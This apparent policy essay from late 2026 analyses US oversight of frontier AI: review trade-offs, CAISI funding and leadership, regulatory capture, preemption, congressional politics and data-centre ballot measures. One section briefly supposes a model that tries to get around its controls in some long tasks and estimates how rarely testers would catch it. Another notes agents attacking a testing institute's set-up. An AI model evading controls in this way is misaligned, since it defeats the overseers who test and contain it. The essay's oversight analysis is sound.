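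Suppose a safe win is worth 1, coming second without a disaster 0.5, and a disaster 0. If the chance of disaster is 20 percent, the expected result without a review is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.21), or about 0.72. If the review cuts the lead to three months, it has to lower the chance of disaster to about 17 percent to match that result. If it uses up the whole lead, it has to lower the chance to between 4 and 5 percent.

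The answer depends heavily on the starting risk. Under these assumptions, if the chance of disaster is only 2 percent, even a perfect review is not worth losing a month of the lead. But if coming second is nearly as good as winning, with a value of 0.9 instead of 0.5, a review that shortens the lead by a month has to prevent only about half a percentage point of risk to be worthwhile.

Disagreements about oversight are often about these two numbers rather than how long a review takes. Sacks has said that if China wins, the United States will probably no longer be "the number one country in the world", and he thinks others have exaggerated the danger from AI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told CNN in 2025 that he didn't think it mattered who got there first, though he also had a financial interest in selling chips to both sides.

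## Whether government has the skill, staff and political support

Even a review that didn't delay developers would need officials able to run it and political support in Congress to authorise it. The United States is short of both, though some of the shortage would be cheap to fix.

### Budgets and staff

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). It also keeps losing its leaders. In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. In November CAISI still had no permanent head.

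A developer large enough to need an outside verifier under the FRONTIER Act spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, more than 300 times CAISI's budget. But a tester doesn't have to match that spending, because it doesn't train the model. AISI's median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. At that price, 100 tests with 12 runs each would cost about $200,000, or 2 percent of CAISI's budget.

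Skilled people are hard to hire. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, a $10 million budget pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers. Most federal salaries are also capped a little below $200,000, while AI companies pay good engineers far more, plus shares. Congress could let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) set its own pay scale, as it has done for the Securities and Exchange Commission.

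Britain's experience suggests that more money would help. Britain's AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million, about a fortieth of what a very large developer spends, yet its tests caught behaviour in Astra that OpenAI's tests had missed. Raising CAISI's budget to the same level would cost about $70 million a year. Senate appropriators have just proposed a slightly larger increase, $77 million, for CISA alone.

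Even with a good budget, AISI was slow in July to notice attacks by its own agents, and it can fully test a closed model only if the developer cooperates.

CISA has far more money than CAISI, but its main job is defending networks rather than evaluating models. MeriTalk reports that the Senate proposal for fiscal year 2027 would give CISA about $2.68 billion. That includes more than $60 million to fill critical positions, which would pay for 300 people at $200,000 each. At least $5 million, or about 0.2 percent of the total, would go to AI-assisted security testing for civilian agencies.

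The NSA probably has the most staff with both hacking skills and clearances, but its budget is classified, so outsiders can't tell how many of them work on AI. People who can judge a model's hacking ability are also useful for breaking into foreign networks, and in a war the agency may well put that work first.

Money could remove most of these shortages within a few years, and a statute might help with CAISI's unstable leadership. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate act. Even if the bill became law, a president could leave the director's job empty.

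### What developers know and officials don't

A developer watches its model throughout training and in daily use, while a government tester usually gets a few weeks with it near the end. Suppose a model tries to get around its controls once in every 1,000 long tasks. A tester who runs 200 tasks has only an 18 percent chance of seeing this even once. A developer that runs 100,000 tasks in-house and checks for this behavior should see about 100 cases.

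This information gap mattered in June, when Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models after another American company reportedly alerted it to a weakness. If officials had tested several developers' models themselves, they could have checked how serious the weakness was, and whether competitors' models shared it, before issuing the order.

In October, three months after the breach at Hugging Face, the government was still working out how it should learn of such problems. That month, the White House assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to develop ways for laboratories to warn officials about breaches and bypassed safeguards, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. In Congress, more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to investigate incidents partly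 through members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies, who may be helpful but can also stop responding.

A statute could give government much of the information it lacks by requiring developers to report incidents and give testers access to internal records. The agencies would then need enough staff to read what they received. Some gaps in government's knowledge would remain, because developers don't fully understand their models either.

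### Officials who depend on the industry

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. It can happen without bribery if officials rely on a company's experts to explain the technology, hope to work there later, or want to avoid a legal fight.

The Commerce Department's handling of chip-smuggling allegations against the data-centre company Megaspeed has raised suspicions of a conflict of interest. According to *New York Times* reporting cited by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025, and Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in November 2026. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and there can be good reasons to give a smuggling case to prosecutors. House Democrats are investigating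 whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but have so far made no finding.

The case matters for AI models because CAISI is part of the same department, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model. A Secretary too close to one company could ignore a dangerous model from that company or be unusually strict with a competitor's.

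Contact with industry does not by itself show that regulators have been captured. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that officials reportedly edited the June executive order to address industry concerns, some of which may have been reasonable. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may want a competent tester, a friendly federal office instead of 50 state regulators, or both.

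Congress could require senior officials to sell shares in the companies they regulate, disclose their meetings with developers, and wait before taking jobs at those companies. Better-paid experts inside government would also reduce its dependence on company advice. Without such measures, regulatory capture would probably get worse over time, since officials and companies would get to know each other better.

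### Classified tests and public results

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls and publishes the results, which help buyers choose safer cars and are no help to anyone who wants to cause an accident. But an attacker could use results from tests of AI models' hacking ability to decide which model to use and which weaknesses to look for, so officials have a reason to keep some of these results secret.

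But secrecy can also hide poor work or political interference. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had since asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

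The White House planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Those problems may be real, because six months earlier Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI, leaving it with several bosses and no permanent director.

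AISI's reports show that a government can safely publish a good deal, including success rates, costs and the mistakes in its own set-up, without giving readers a working attack. A statute could require CAISI to do the same within a fixed period and to give the classified part to an inspector outside the White House. The NSA would have to keep more of its benchmark secret.

### Federal law and state law

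Congress can override, or preempt, state law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding their own requirements on the subjects it covers. Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for products sold nationwide, and can fairly add that national security is a federal responsibility. Opponents worry that a weak federal law would replace stronger state laws already in force.

Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, is reportedly rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. If the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, for example, both versions would override California's 15-day limit, but only the new version would let another state require reports within 24 hours. Obernolte, Trahan's Republican co-sponsor, has not yet agreed to the changes, so the bill could lose its bipartisan support.

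The administration has also opposed some state rules in court. The Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury. That law has little to do with hacking or stolen weights, and a federal law on frontier security doesn't need to settle questions such as whether landlords may use biased software to choose tenants. This is a reason to keep preemption narrow.

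A statute could end this dispute, and a compromise may get easier with time. Lau and colleagues count 30 Democratic governors after the midterms, and six more states under full Democratic control. If those states pass different AI laws, companies may accept real federal duties in exchange for having the same rules in every state.

### Committees and the president's veto

Responsibility for AI is divided among several congressional committees. The House Science Committee handled the bill on CAISI, while the American AI Security Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. The Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips in December. A bill that covered testing, data centres and exports could need the approval of several chairmen, any of whom might delay it.

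As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint House-Senate committee, but he lost the 1 December vote for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said what he thinks of the proposal.

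Each chamber of Congress can create a special panel by its own vote, without new money or the president's signature. But such panels usually can't send bills to the floor. The existing committees might achieve more by agreeing on which parts of AI oversight each will handle.

President Trump's opposition is harder to overcome. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the Senate's usual method of blocking a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes, so 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join them.

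Congress could also put AI rules into a bill that Trump badly wants, such as the annual defence bill. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework from March. That framework covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI, but not testing models for hacking ability, so a law aligned with it might not address the main security problem. Otherwise, supporters of binding rules may have to wait for Trump to change his mind or leave office in January 2029.

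### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump has responded with a task force, which he announced on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It first met on 15 October and has 120 days to report, so its deadline would be about 12 February if the count began with that meeting. One committee, led by Michael, handles incident reporting and response. The others cover critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

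The group's report will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group's reported charter also proposes studying whether laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of breaches. If Trump's own officials recommended compulsory reporting, Republicans would have political cover to vote for it.

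There are reasons for doubt. The Force can coordinate agencies and make recommendations, but it cannot create legal duties for companies. It must also carry out the September accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page of voluntary commitments. David Sacks, who has campaigned against regulation, leads the Force's study of risks. Michael handled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so developers might hesitate to report their failures to him early.

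Trahan objected that the Force lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress. A statute could make its work more permanent, but the Force's first report should at least show whether the administration is willing to move beyond voluntary promises.

### Industry money in the midterms

Elon Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates in the 2026 elections, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). This was the most any individual donor had ever given in one election cycle, though much of it presumably had nothing to do with AI. Data Center Resistance, which opposes the companies, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent their opponents by about 100 to 1 in the local votes on data centres.

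Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, struggled to turn their spending into wins. Voters angry about a large building near their homes are probably hard to persuade with advertisements.

Lobbying may work better on technical questions that few voters follow, such as whether a developer's 30-day review can restart after an update. Trump withdrew his first draft order in May after calls from a few technology leaders. Those calls cost them far less than an election campaign. Nvidia has already looked for Democratic lobbyists ahead of the new Congress. The Supreme Court treats independent political spending as protected speech, so a statute can do little to limit it. Congress can still require more disclosure, and public attention can make an industry's support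 less valuable to a candidate.

### What the polls asked

Election-day polling had large samples. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) reports that SSRS, a polling firm, questioned tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points for the full sample. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) lists about 79,000 respondents for most questions and about 39,000 for some. With samples of that size, the wording of a question affects the results more than chance does.

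The first two results in the table come from an NBC exit poll that Nazzaro and Frazin describe in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The Heatmap result appears in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), and the AP-NORC result is in the Associated Press' December report.

| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
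| NBC, November 2026 | Midterm voters | Importance of AI and data centres to their vote for Congress | 23 percent "crucial", 33 percent "major" |
| NBC, November 2026 | Midterm voters | A new data centre in their community | 76 percent opposed |
| Heatmap, August 2026 | General public | Data centres in their community | 75 percent opposed |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | General public | Speed of AI development | 64 percent "too fast" |

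Nazzaro and Frazin say the first question was about data centres, while Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it covered AI and data centres together. If it covered both, voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about rogue agents would have given the same answer.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, who could name several, but not their most important issue. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but voters were less concerned about them than about the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

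The AP-NORC question is the most relevant to oversight of models, and it suggests that many people would accept some delay. But someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs and have no opinion on whether the NSA should test a model. None of the four questions offered a choice between safety checks and staying ahead of China.

### Electricity and land are separate from national security

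On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. They chose new limits or requirements in every case except Harwood, North Dakota. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* covers all 41 results. Early reports gave smaller totals because officials were still counting.

The measures on data centres dealt mostly with electricity demand, building size, farmland and residents' say in new projects. The most common kind capped a site's power, often at 25 megawatts. Some banned new sites, and others lasted only 180 days. One in Kansas placed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

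A 25-megawatt cap is a poor way to control dangerous models, though it is a sensible way to limit the load on a local grid. If each H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a 25-megawatt site can run about 18,000 of them. At full speed, those chips would reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 65 days. The same cap also applies to companies that use their chips for unrelated work, such as streaming films.

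Local bans on data centres could make security worse if developers moved to places with weaker protection. A developer turned away by Ohio may build in another state, which probably matters little, or in the Gulf, where Iranian drones have already hit data centres. Texas matters more than any town because it accounts for roughly a quarter of the American capacity due to open by 2030. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on construction.

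Developers could remove much of the local opposition by paying for new power lines, using less water and compensating nearby residents. A House bill, the No Harm Data Centers Act, would make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure. People who object to losing farmland, or to AI itself, might still vote against data centres.

Congress may find it easier to deal with data-centre electricity costs than with frontier models. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from some of those costs, according to Crowell & Moring. The vote was procedural, but the majority was larger than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Senators could support the bill and tell voters they had acted on AI, even though it would not require anyone to test a model.
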